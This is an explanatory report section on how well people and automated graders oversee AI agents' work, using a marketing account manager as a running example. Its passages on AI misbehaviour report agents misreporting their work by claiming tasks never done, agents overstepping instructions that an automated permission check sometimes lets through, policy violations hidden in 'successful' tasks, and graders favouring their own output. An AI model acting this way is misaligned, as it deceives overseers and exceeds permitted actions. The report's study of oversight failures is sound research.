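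Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They had not simply clicked through the rest:

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
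| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, one of them through a general check and one by reading and editing the code.

Participants most often missed defects because their checks weren't relevant to them. One task asked for a program to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognize what it meant.

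Participants also could rarely tell when they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded. They spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, versus 5.8 where they didn't), but some of that difference must be the time spent making the fix.

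Seeing a mistake may sharpen attention, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

These were short exercises that some participants considered low-stakes, and Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks like these. The catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% partly reflects which defects the researchers chose. Participants probably caught a larger share of the defects than they would at work, because four of the six tasks contained one, which gave them reason to be suspicious. The account manager would have far less reason to check an agent that gets one report in 50 wrong.

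People miss most errors in other kinds of review too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Peer reviewers do about as badly with papers written by people. In one trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Low catch rates are therefore partly a general problem with checking someone else's work. Agents add to the problem by producing much more work to check. If 50 of the account manager's 1,000 reports contained errors and she caught 39% of those reports, about 30 faulty ones would still go out.

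### The strain of supervising AI

Supervision is tiring as well as unreliable, according to Bedard, Kropp and colleagues' *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). They surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies about mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Marketing, the account manager's field, had the highest rate of any occupation at 26%, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Only about 9% of managers and leaders reported it.

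Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools* summarises findings that workers who did a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did less. Workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, but less productive beyond that. Those with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors than those without it.

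A survey like this can't show that supervising AI caused the errors. Demanding jobs may lead people both to supervise more tools and to make more mistakes, and exhausted people may remember more of their mistakes. According to daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents*, the same survey found that burnout was 15% lower where people used AI to take over repetitive tasks. Compiling 20 reports by hand and reading 20 written by an agent are both repetitive, so it isn't obvious which of these effects the account manager would feel more.

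### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, someone who supervises an agent spends less time looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and working through problems herself. As those abilities fade, she relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary, and becomes less able to notice the agent's mistakes. They add that developers who train agents on careless approvals may also make the agents worse.

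Their evidence that people supervise agents poorly is strong and agrees with the experiments above, but by itself it doesn't show that supervision is getting worse. Someone who catches 39% of errors today may have caught the same share a year ago.

As evidence of the decline, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "deskilling", the loss of skill through disuse, and a study in which people who wrote essays with an AI model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. They describe the brain study as initial evidence, and it doesn't test their claim directly. The participants were writing, not overseeing an agent, and brain activity during a task doesn't show whether a person has lost an ability. A direct test would follow two groups for several months, one doing the work and the other supervising an agent that did it, and then give both the same planted errors to find. Without such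 an experiment, the claim is a reasonable extension of Bainbridge's argument but not an established finding about agents.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If supervising agents erodes programming skill, oversight should therefore suffer. However, participants who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects than those who seldom did. With only 36 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

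That second clue also casts doubt on the view that these problems are temporary and that users will learn when to trust agents, as they once learned to use search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

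People can learn to review better, at least over an hour or so. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them which of their solutions were wrong. In the second round, participants chose more relevant checks and understood the results better, but did not check more often. The account manager has no such list of her mistakes, so if she and the client both miss an error, the week appears to have gone well and she learns to trust the agent a little more. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agent more often than beginners do, but nobody knows whether they catch a larger share of its mistakes.

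Others object that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend several tools along with changes in how employers organise the work. But they caution that an explanation helps only a reviewer who reads it critically, and that a wrong explanation can also bias the reviewer's judgement. A better interface also doesn't stop reviewers from getting tired.

Yan's simulation supports them on this. In a third group, an AI model screened the assistant's actions first, let eight through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved these seven 46% of the time. This suggests that a warning needs to explain why an action is questionable, as well as flag it for review.

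In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model decides whether to block risky actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% through. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Yan's participants let 40% of overreach through when they had to approve each action, but the figures are not directly comparable because their tasks were everyday ones. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off permission requests, and concedes that it may be less safe for anyone who actually reads each request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission, a mistake the user is best placed to correct if she is paying attention.

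## Why do people disagree about what great output is?

Two sensible people can disagree about whether a client report is good, even if it has no errors. In experiments on catching mistakes, by contrast, researchers know the right answer in every case because they plant the errors.

People disagree partly because they use "good" for three different levels of quality. Output is correct if its factual claims are true and it follows the instructions. It is acceptable if the recipient can use it for its purpose without sending it back. It is great if it helps the recipient noticeably more than acceptable work would, for example by including useful information she hadn't thought to ask for.

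Suppose one of the account manager's clients spent £11,996 on advertising this week, and its online sales fell by 10%. The client would send back a report with 400 rows of accurate figures, but would accept one that rounded the spending to £12,000. A great report would trace the fall in sales to a broken checkout page. But if that report also understated the spending by £4,000, the client might stop believing its explanation.

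Whether the report is acceptable or great depends on who is reading it and what they need it for.

### Four people and one sentence

Suppose the draft for this client includes the sentence "We expect sales to recover next month." Four people might react to it differently, including the agency's compliance officer, who makes sure that the firm follows the law and its own rules:

| Person | What they want from the report | What they might do with the sentence |
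|---|---|---|
| Account manager | A draft that sounds like her and needs little editing | Keep it, because she says this sort of thing on the phone |
| Her manager | A client who renews the contract | Add a cheerful line about the agency's next campaign |
| Client | Enough warning to change next month's budget | Ask what the expectation is based on |
| Compliance officer | No claims that the agency can't support | Delete it, because it sounds like a promise |

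All four have understood the sentence, and each is doing their job properly. Better writing can sometimes satisfy several of them at once. If true, "Sales also fell in this week last year and recovered within a month" gives the client a reason and the compliance officer a claim the agency can prove. But if the manager wants bad news softened and the client wants it plain, somebody at the agency has to choose, however well the agent writes.

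The account manager often chooses by default, because nobody else sees the draft. An agent that learns from her edits will learn what she likes to send, which may not be what the client needs, especially because people sometimes prefer flattering output to accurate output.

### Error, purpose and taste

Suppose two managers at the agency read the same report, and only one calls it great. One of them may have made an error. If the one who praised it overlooked a wrong total, she will change her mind when her colleague points it out.

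Two people may also disagree because they have different purposes in mind. One may be judging a quick update for a marketing director to read on her phone, and the other a record for the client's finance team to keep. They will probably agree once they settle who the report is for. If they know the same facts and picture the same reader but still disagree, they differ in taste. For example, one may like a friendly opening that the other finds tiresome.

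The agency should correct errors, and somebody with authority should choose between purposes. The agency can often leave matters of taste alone, or let the client decide. Averaging the managers' scores does none of this. If one manager gives the report 9 out of 10 because she didn't check the total, and the other gives it 3 because she checked and found it was wrong, the average of 6 doesn't show that the report needs correcting.

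### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same verdict, but some verdicts would match by luck. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, now called Cohen's kappa.

Suppose two managers each read the same 100 reports. Each calls 60 of them great, and they give the same verdict on 70:

| | Manager B: great | Manager B: not great | Total |
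|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A: great | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Manager A: not great | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If each manager had handed out her verdicts at random, both would have said "great" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of reports and "not great" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance alone would therefore give 52% agreement. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond chance, divided by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

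κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. So 70% agreement is only three-eighths of the way from chance to complete agreement.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. Suppose the managers instead judge whether each of the 100 reports is acceptable. Each accepts 95, and they agree on 92. Chance would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. Each manager rejects five reports, but they have only one rejection in common.

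A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right. Two managers who never check a report's totals can agree perfectly about its quality even when one of the totals is wrong.

### How often experts agree

Experienced professionals seem to agree with each other about as often as the two hypothetical managers do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 work tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work that took an expert about seven hours on average.

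For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with an AI model's. The researchers didn't tell the experts which was which, though they could sometimes guess, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time on OpenAI's measure, which gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, less suitable for such scores. But two experts guessing at random would score at least 50% on this measure if both chose each verdict at the same rates. The real experts were therefore at most 42% of the way from chance to complete agreement, even though they shared an occupation and saw the same request.

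What they valued also affected which model won. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude came first overall, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, but an agency that cared mainly about correct totals might have preferred GPT-5.

Losing a comparison did not necessarily make the work bad. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's:

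| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Approximate share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud | 3% |
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |

In nearly half of these ratings, the work was judged acceptable but not the better of the two. In almost a quarter, the new expert reversed the original verdict.

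Models have since improved a great deal on this test. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, counting wins and ties, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) switched to a variant called GDPval-AA, which rates models relative to one another. The results tables in OpenAI's September announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* leave out GDPval altogether. The 84.9% is therefore the latest of these scores to compare a model directly with professionals.

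### Whole projects for a paying client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used larger and messier projects. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Most were past jobs by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

Agents receive the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the work they had commissioned. The researchers first tried grading each project with a rubric, a written list of criteria, but work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards.

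In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic defects rather than matters of taste. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% included corrupted files. Some agents produced eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The testing setup had also improved along with the models. A second agent now checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

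In the original study, evaluators agreed on passes and failures 94.4% of the time. Nearly everything failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators also compared two AI submissions and said which was better, or called them equal. They agreed in 57% of cases, against 33% by chance, which is about 36% of the way from chance to complete agreement. They picked opposite winners only 6% of the time, so most disagreements were over whether one submission was better at all.

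Mazeika and colleagues expected people to agree less often on whether agents' work passes or fails as the work became more complex. It is easy to see that an eight-second video is too short, but harder to judge whether a competent one is as good as a freelancer's. The 41.3% figure probably depends on many more close judgements than the 2.5% figure did.

### What "at least as good as a professional" leaves out

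GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but it scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元. Both benchmarks compare AI output with professional work, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks are mainly office documents with full instructions, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, games and films. The account manager's reports are closer to GDPval tasks, and report writing was one of the few things agents already did well on the Remote Labor Index in 2025.

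Even a high score on similar work would leave her with several open questions. Both tests compare each piece of work with one professional's attempt, which may not have been that person's best. The judges also stand in for the recipient. A marketing expert can say whether a report looks professional, but doesn't know that this client hates surprises or was promised an answer about the checkout page.

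The tests also leave out much of the work that surrounds the report. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. When its researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A client may need months to tell whether the agency's advice was good.

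A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If the agent's reports lost to the account manager's own 15% of the time, and experts rated the losing reports as they rated GPT-5's losing work, then 150 of 1,000 reports a year would lose. About 44 of those would be unfit to send, including four or five catastrophic ones. Her agent may do better or worse, but if one of its reports insulted a client, the 850 that matched or beat hers would not make up for it with that client.

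An employer may also set a higher standard than either test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general ranking of AI capabilities.

### Work that costs the recipient time

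Output that looks great to the sender can be a nuisance to the recipient. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo it.

Suppose the agent starts writing three-page reports instead of one-page ones. The drafts look thorough, so the account manager stops adding to them and saves five minutes on each. Each client now needs ten extra minutes to find the part that matters. Every Friday, she saves 100 minutes and her 20 clients lose a total of 200, but the agency records only the time she saves.

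Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Co-workers were the largest source, at 40%, while 18% went from staff to their managers.

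The survey is good evidence that many office workers resent some of the AI-written material they receive, but much weaker evidence of how much time that material wastes. Respondents had to remember the work, guess whether AI had produced it, judge its quality and estimate how long they had spent on it. A respondent who dislikes AI could count an adequate memo as workslop, and one who didn't recognise AI's involvement would count nothing. People also sent each other padded reports before AI, so some of the two hours would probably have been lost anyway.

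BetterUp turns these estimates into a cost of $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The $9 million makes sense only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, because applying it to every employee would give about $22 million. Both figures are also affected by the errors in people's recollections. Fortune (2025) described the survey as still in progress when the findings came out. BetterUp also promotes its own coaching platform alongside the findings, so it has a reason to want the problem to look expensive.

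### Standards that change during grading

The account manager might try to avoid these arguments by writing down exactly what makes a report great before her agent produces one. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people have trouble doing this even for a much simpler task.

In one study, nine professionals who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks on a model's output. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants could write criteria, accept the tool's suggestions, or mark some outputs good or bad first. They changed their criteria as they marked more outputs, which the researchers call criteria drift.

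Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. At other times they reinterpreted an existing one. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Several also had to decide how to treat hashtags, and those who agreed to a rule against them could reasonably interpret it in different ways. For "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave the company out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol.

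Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging any outputs. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, despite no longer thinking it was bad. So a grade can differ from what the person believes even at the moment she gives it.

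The study involved nine people doing one short exercise that most of them hadn't chosen, so it can't show how common or how large such drift is in ordinary work. The account manager can also set some requirements in advance. Every report must go to the right client and give the right total, and reading 50 reports won't change her mind about that. Drift is more likely to affect what she means by "clear", "too long" or "useful", and those judgments account for most of the difference between an acceptable report and a great one.

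Drift can also reflect either better judgement or lower standards. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. In January, the account manager might send back any report that doesn't explain why costs rose, but by July, after about 500 reports, she might let such reports through. She may have learned that clients skip the explanation, or she may just have stopped expecting one.

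She could measure the change by grading some of January's reports again in July, without looking at her old marks, and calculating kappa between the two sets of marks. A low kappa would mean that her verdicts had changed, but she would have to ask her clients whether they had changed for the better.

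## How can an organisation measure quality that is a matter of judgement?

An agency that can't permanently define "great" work still has to make decisions that depend on the definition, such as whether to adopt a new version of an agent. It can write down criteria, compare drafts side by side, have an AI model grade the work, or track what happens to the work once people use it. Each method measures a proxy for quality, so the agency needs to know what that proxy is.

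### A rubric for the client report

With a rubric, a grader gives several small verdicts instead of one large one. For the account manager's weekly reports, the rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | Pass mark | Every figure matches the advertising platform |
| Recipient | Pass mark | Right client, right week, nobody else's data |
| Promises | Pass mark | No forecast or commitment that the agency can't support |
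| Insight | Grade out of 10 | 3: lists the figures. 6: points out what changed. 9: explains why, and what the client could do about it |
| Tone | Grade out of 10 | 3: would annoy this client. 6: polite but could be for anyone. 9: suits this client, with bad news stated plainly |

A draft that fails a pass mark doesn't go out, however good the rest of it is. If the agency averaged accuracy with everything else, good writing could make up for a false figure. Suppose accuracy counted for 40% of the score. A report with a wrong total might get 2 for accuracy and 9 for the rest, for a score of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2. A correct but dull report, with 10 for accuracy and 3 for the rest, would score only 5.8.

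Insight and tone need weights, and the weights can decide which draft wins:

| | Insight | Tone | Score if insight counts 0.7 and tone 0.3 | Score if insight counts 0.4 and tone 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 5 | **7.8** | 6.6 |
| Draft B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | **7.8** |

If insight has weight w and tone has weight 1 − w, draft A scores 5 + 4w and draft B scores 9 − 3w. The scores are equal when w = 4/7, or about 0.57, so a manager who gives insight a weight of 0.6 will choose A and one who gives it 0.55 will choose B, even if they agree on every grade. The agency should fix the weights before anyone sees the drafts, or people can pick whichever weights favour the draft they already like. It can also keep the measures separate and set a minimum for each before testing starts, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends.

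*FinProBench* (2026) derives its criteria from real professional work, and warns that a model asked to write them in one go produces superficial ones that mostly repeat the task. The account manager could start with the reports that clients have praised or sent back. Somebody at the agency must still choose among reasonable standards. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) argues that in financial research, where more than one analysis may be defensible, a rubric should follow a standard that the institution can inspect and control.

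Rubrics fail mainly because they omit criteria that matter. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to grade agents on 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best agent passed 24.0% at the first attempt in January 2026. *BankerToolBench* (2026) objects that the grading typically used fewer than three criteria per task. A client report can meet three criteria and still be poor in ways that the rubric doesn't list. The Remote Labor Index gave up on rubrics for the same reason.

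### Comparing drafts side by side

Two managers who can't agree on whether a draft deserves 7 or 8 may still agree that it is better than another draft. Side-by-side comparison needs no scale or list of criteria, so it can pick up qualities that nobody thought to write down. But it shows only which draft is better, and both could contain the same wrong total.

The graders also shouldn't know who or what produced each piece of work, which is hard to arrange. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's style could identify it, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude tended to write in the first person. An expert who noticed these habits could favour or mark down a model without meaning to.

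Small differences take many comparisons to detect. Suppose the agency tries a new version of the agent on one Friday's 20 reports, and the account manager prefers the new draft 12 times. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be about a 25% chance of her preferring the new one at least 12 times. She would need about 400 comparisons to distinguish a version that wins 55% of them from one that wins half.

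### Building an automated grader

Few agencies will pay someone to make 400 comparisons, so many organisations use an automated grader, also called an LLM judge, which is an AI model that scores another model's output.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends using ordinary code to grade anything with a definite answer and an AI model only for the rest. For the client report, a program would check the totals and a model would grade insight and tone. Anthropic suggests a separate grader for each quality, which should make it less likely that a draft's tone raises its score for insight. It also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to judge.

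The agency then has to check the grader against people. Two managers could grade 100 old reports independently, run the grader on the same reports, and rewrite its instructions based on where its grades differ from theirs. They should then repeat the check on reports they haven't used, because they will have fitted the instructions to the first 100. They also need to count separately how many bad reports the grader passes and how many good ones it fails, because if most reports are acceptable, a grader that passes everything will still agree with the managers most of the time.

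Automated graders do much better on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a grader matched human labels on 96.86% of 732 rubric items, and gave the same answer three times in a row on 553 of 556. GDPval's grader, which judged which of two whole pieces of work was better, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If guessing scores about 50%, the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that a newer grader agreed with experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72%, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

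A grader can be consistent on individual items but inconsistent in its overall grades. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and graded the follow-ups with long rubrics. They ran two graders four times each on the same 52 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on more than 92% of individual items, but the same overall grade on only 58% of submissions. A submission had to pass every relevant item, so one changed rating could change the overall grade. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on individual items but gave the same overall grade on 87% of submissions. An organisation that relies on the overall grade should therefore test directly how consistent that grade is.

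### What human disagreement does to the check

Suppose three managers give a report 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. Researchers often take the median, 7, as the right answer. A grader that gives every report 7 without judging it will match the median exactly, while the managers differ from one another by an average of 2.7 points. By this measure, the grader looks better than any of the managers.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three sets of software engineering ratings. In one set, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' descriptions of code changes, from 0 to 4. Depending on the criterion, at least two volunteers differed by two or more points on 45% to 50% of the messages. GPT-4 appeared to be better than people at judging how well these disputed messages explained a change.

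For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues held out each volunteer in turn and measured how closely that person agreed with the median of the other five, and GPT-4's apparent advantage shrank. When they put a person in the grader's place in a separate set of code-summary ratings, that person seemed to gain the same kind of advantage on disputed items. Across all items, the best grader from each original study agreed with people less closely than a held-out person did, and three newer models brought no consistent improvement.

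The agency can use the same method by checking how well one manager's grades predict her colleagues' grades. If they do so only moderately well, the agency shouldn't expect the grader to do better. Even if the grader matches the manager, the agency can't tell whether it is right in the cases where managers differ.

Checking one AI grader against another is cheaper but can badly mislead. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which people and AI models labelled the same 90 items. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies agreed at 0.60. The models may have agreed only because they shared habits. The researchers plan to measure agreement among people before they score any grader, human or AI, against the labels.

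### Length, position and the grader's own style

Early automated graders often favoured the answer they read first, or the longer one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether newer graders still do. They changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the same question.

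Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for one model from 2024 and 21 in 100 for another, but at most 6 in 100 for each of five models from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five newer models marked padding down, often enough to favour the worse answer once the researchers had padded the better one. Many of the agency's clients would also dislike padding, but a report that needs three pages could unfairly lose marks for its length.

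The newer graders were no less sensitive to emotional tone and citations than the old ones. Some of this sensitivity may be good judgement, because the citations were invented and rewriting answers in an angry or cheerful tone may have made them less clear. Still, a grader that marks down emotional writing could underrate a warm report for a client who likes warmth.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per verdict. All eight models changed verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, despite instructions to ignore it. An agency that uses one can remove this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

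Language models used as graders also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". Even there, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed output if they had written it. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it made few such mistakes because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, so it may also distort grades for tone.

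The bias was worse in side-by-side comparisons than with rubrics. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. If the account manager's agent runs on a Claude model, the agency should at least choose a grader from another developer.

### Test sets drawn from real failures

To compare versions of an agent, the agency needs to give them the same work. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The agency's tasks might include the week when the agent opened an old spreadsheet, and the week when a client in the middle of a merger wanted no report at all. Each task should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently, and should come with a known good answer to prove that it can be done.

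The set should also include cases where the agent ought to hold back. If every task rewards explaining a fall in sales, the agency may choose an agent that explains every small dip. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, and had to add questions that needed no search.

A low score can result from a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic's researchers fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. The researchers now read records of individual attempts before they trust a score.

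Anthropic generally advises grading what an agent produces rather than the steps it took, because agents often find good approaches that the test's designers hadn't thought of. This works less well when a bad step doesn't show in the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined simulated customer-service tasks that a benchmark had marked as successfully completed by three models. Between 27% and 78% of these successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or misstating it to the customer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the models were older and GPT-5 graded all the conversations, including its own.

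Agents can also misreport their own work. Of the 135 papers that agents wrote for Lee and colleagues, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that did not match its records. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed these problems.

The agency can let the agent choose how to do the task and still require it to meet a few conditions to pass. The agent must use this week's data and stay out of the contracts folder. If a report tells a client "we tested your checkout page", the agent's log must contain a record of the test.

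### How a good average hides unreliable work

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so a fair test repeats each task. Anthropic describes two ways to score the repeated attempts. "Pass@k" is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is useful if the account manager will choose the best of several drafts. "Pass^k" is the chance that all k succeed, which matters when each attempt goes straight to a client. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its failures are independent, it will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³).

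Suppose the account manager's agent gets 98% of its reports right. The chance that all 20 are right on a given Friday is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about one Friday in three will have at least one bad report. Over 50 weeks, about 13 of the 20 clients will receive one or more.

This assumes that the failures are spread at random. With the same 98% average, one client could get all 20 of the bad reports out of 1,000, in 20 weeks out of 50, while the other 19 clients get none. That one client would probably leave. In the customer-service tests, GPT-5 completed 79% of retail tasks on average and succeeded in all four attempts on 58%. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been 39% (0.79⁴), so they must have been concentrated in certain tasks. An employer that finds such a pattern can keep those tasks for people.

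Leading models can be unreliable even on easy work. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether models consistently answer questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It repeats each question and also asks close variants of it. Models from several companies fail some of these questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would make an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time look excellent.

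### Measures from live work

The agency can also learn from what happens to real reports, which include clients and problems that no test set anticipated. The data are cheap to collect and easy to misread:

| What the agency sees | The encouraging explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The account manager edits little before sending | The drafts are good | She isn't reading them |
| She spends less time on rework | The drafts have fewer faults | The faults now reach clients |
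| Few clients complain | They are satisfied | They haven't noticed, or have stopped reading |
| Clients renew their contracts | The reports help them | Their sales went up |

The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing £8,000 to £12,000 alters a couple of characters, while rewording a greeting may alter fifty. The agency would learn more by sorting edits into factual corrections, changes for this particular client, and matters of taste.

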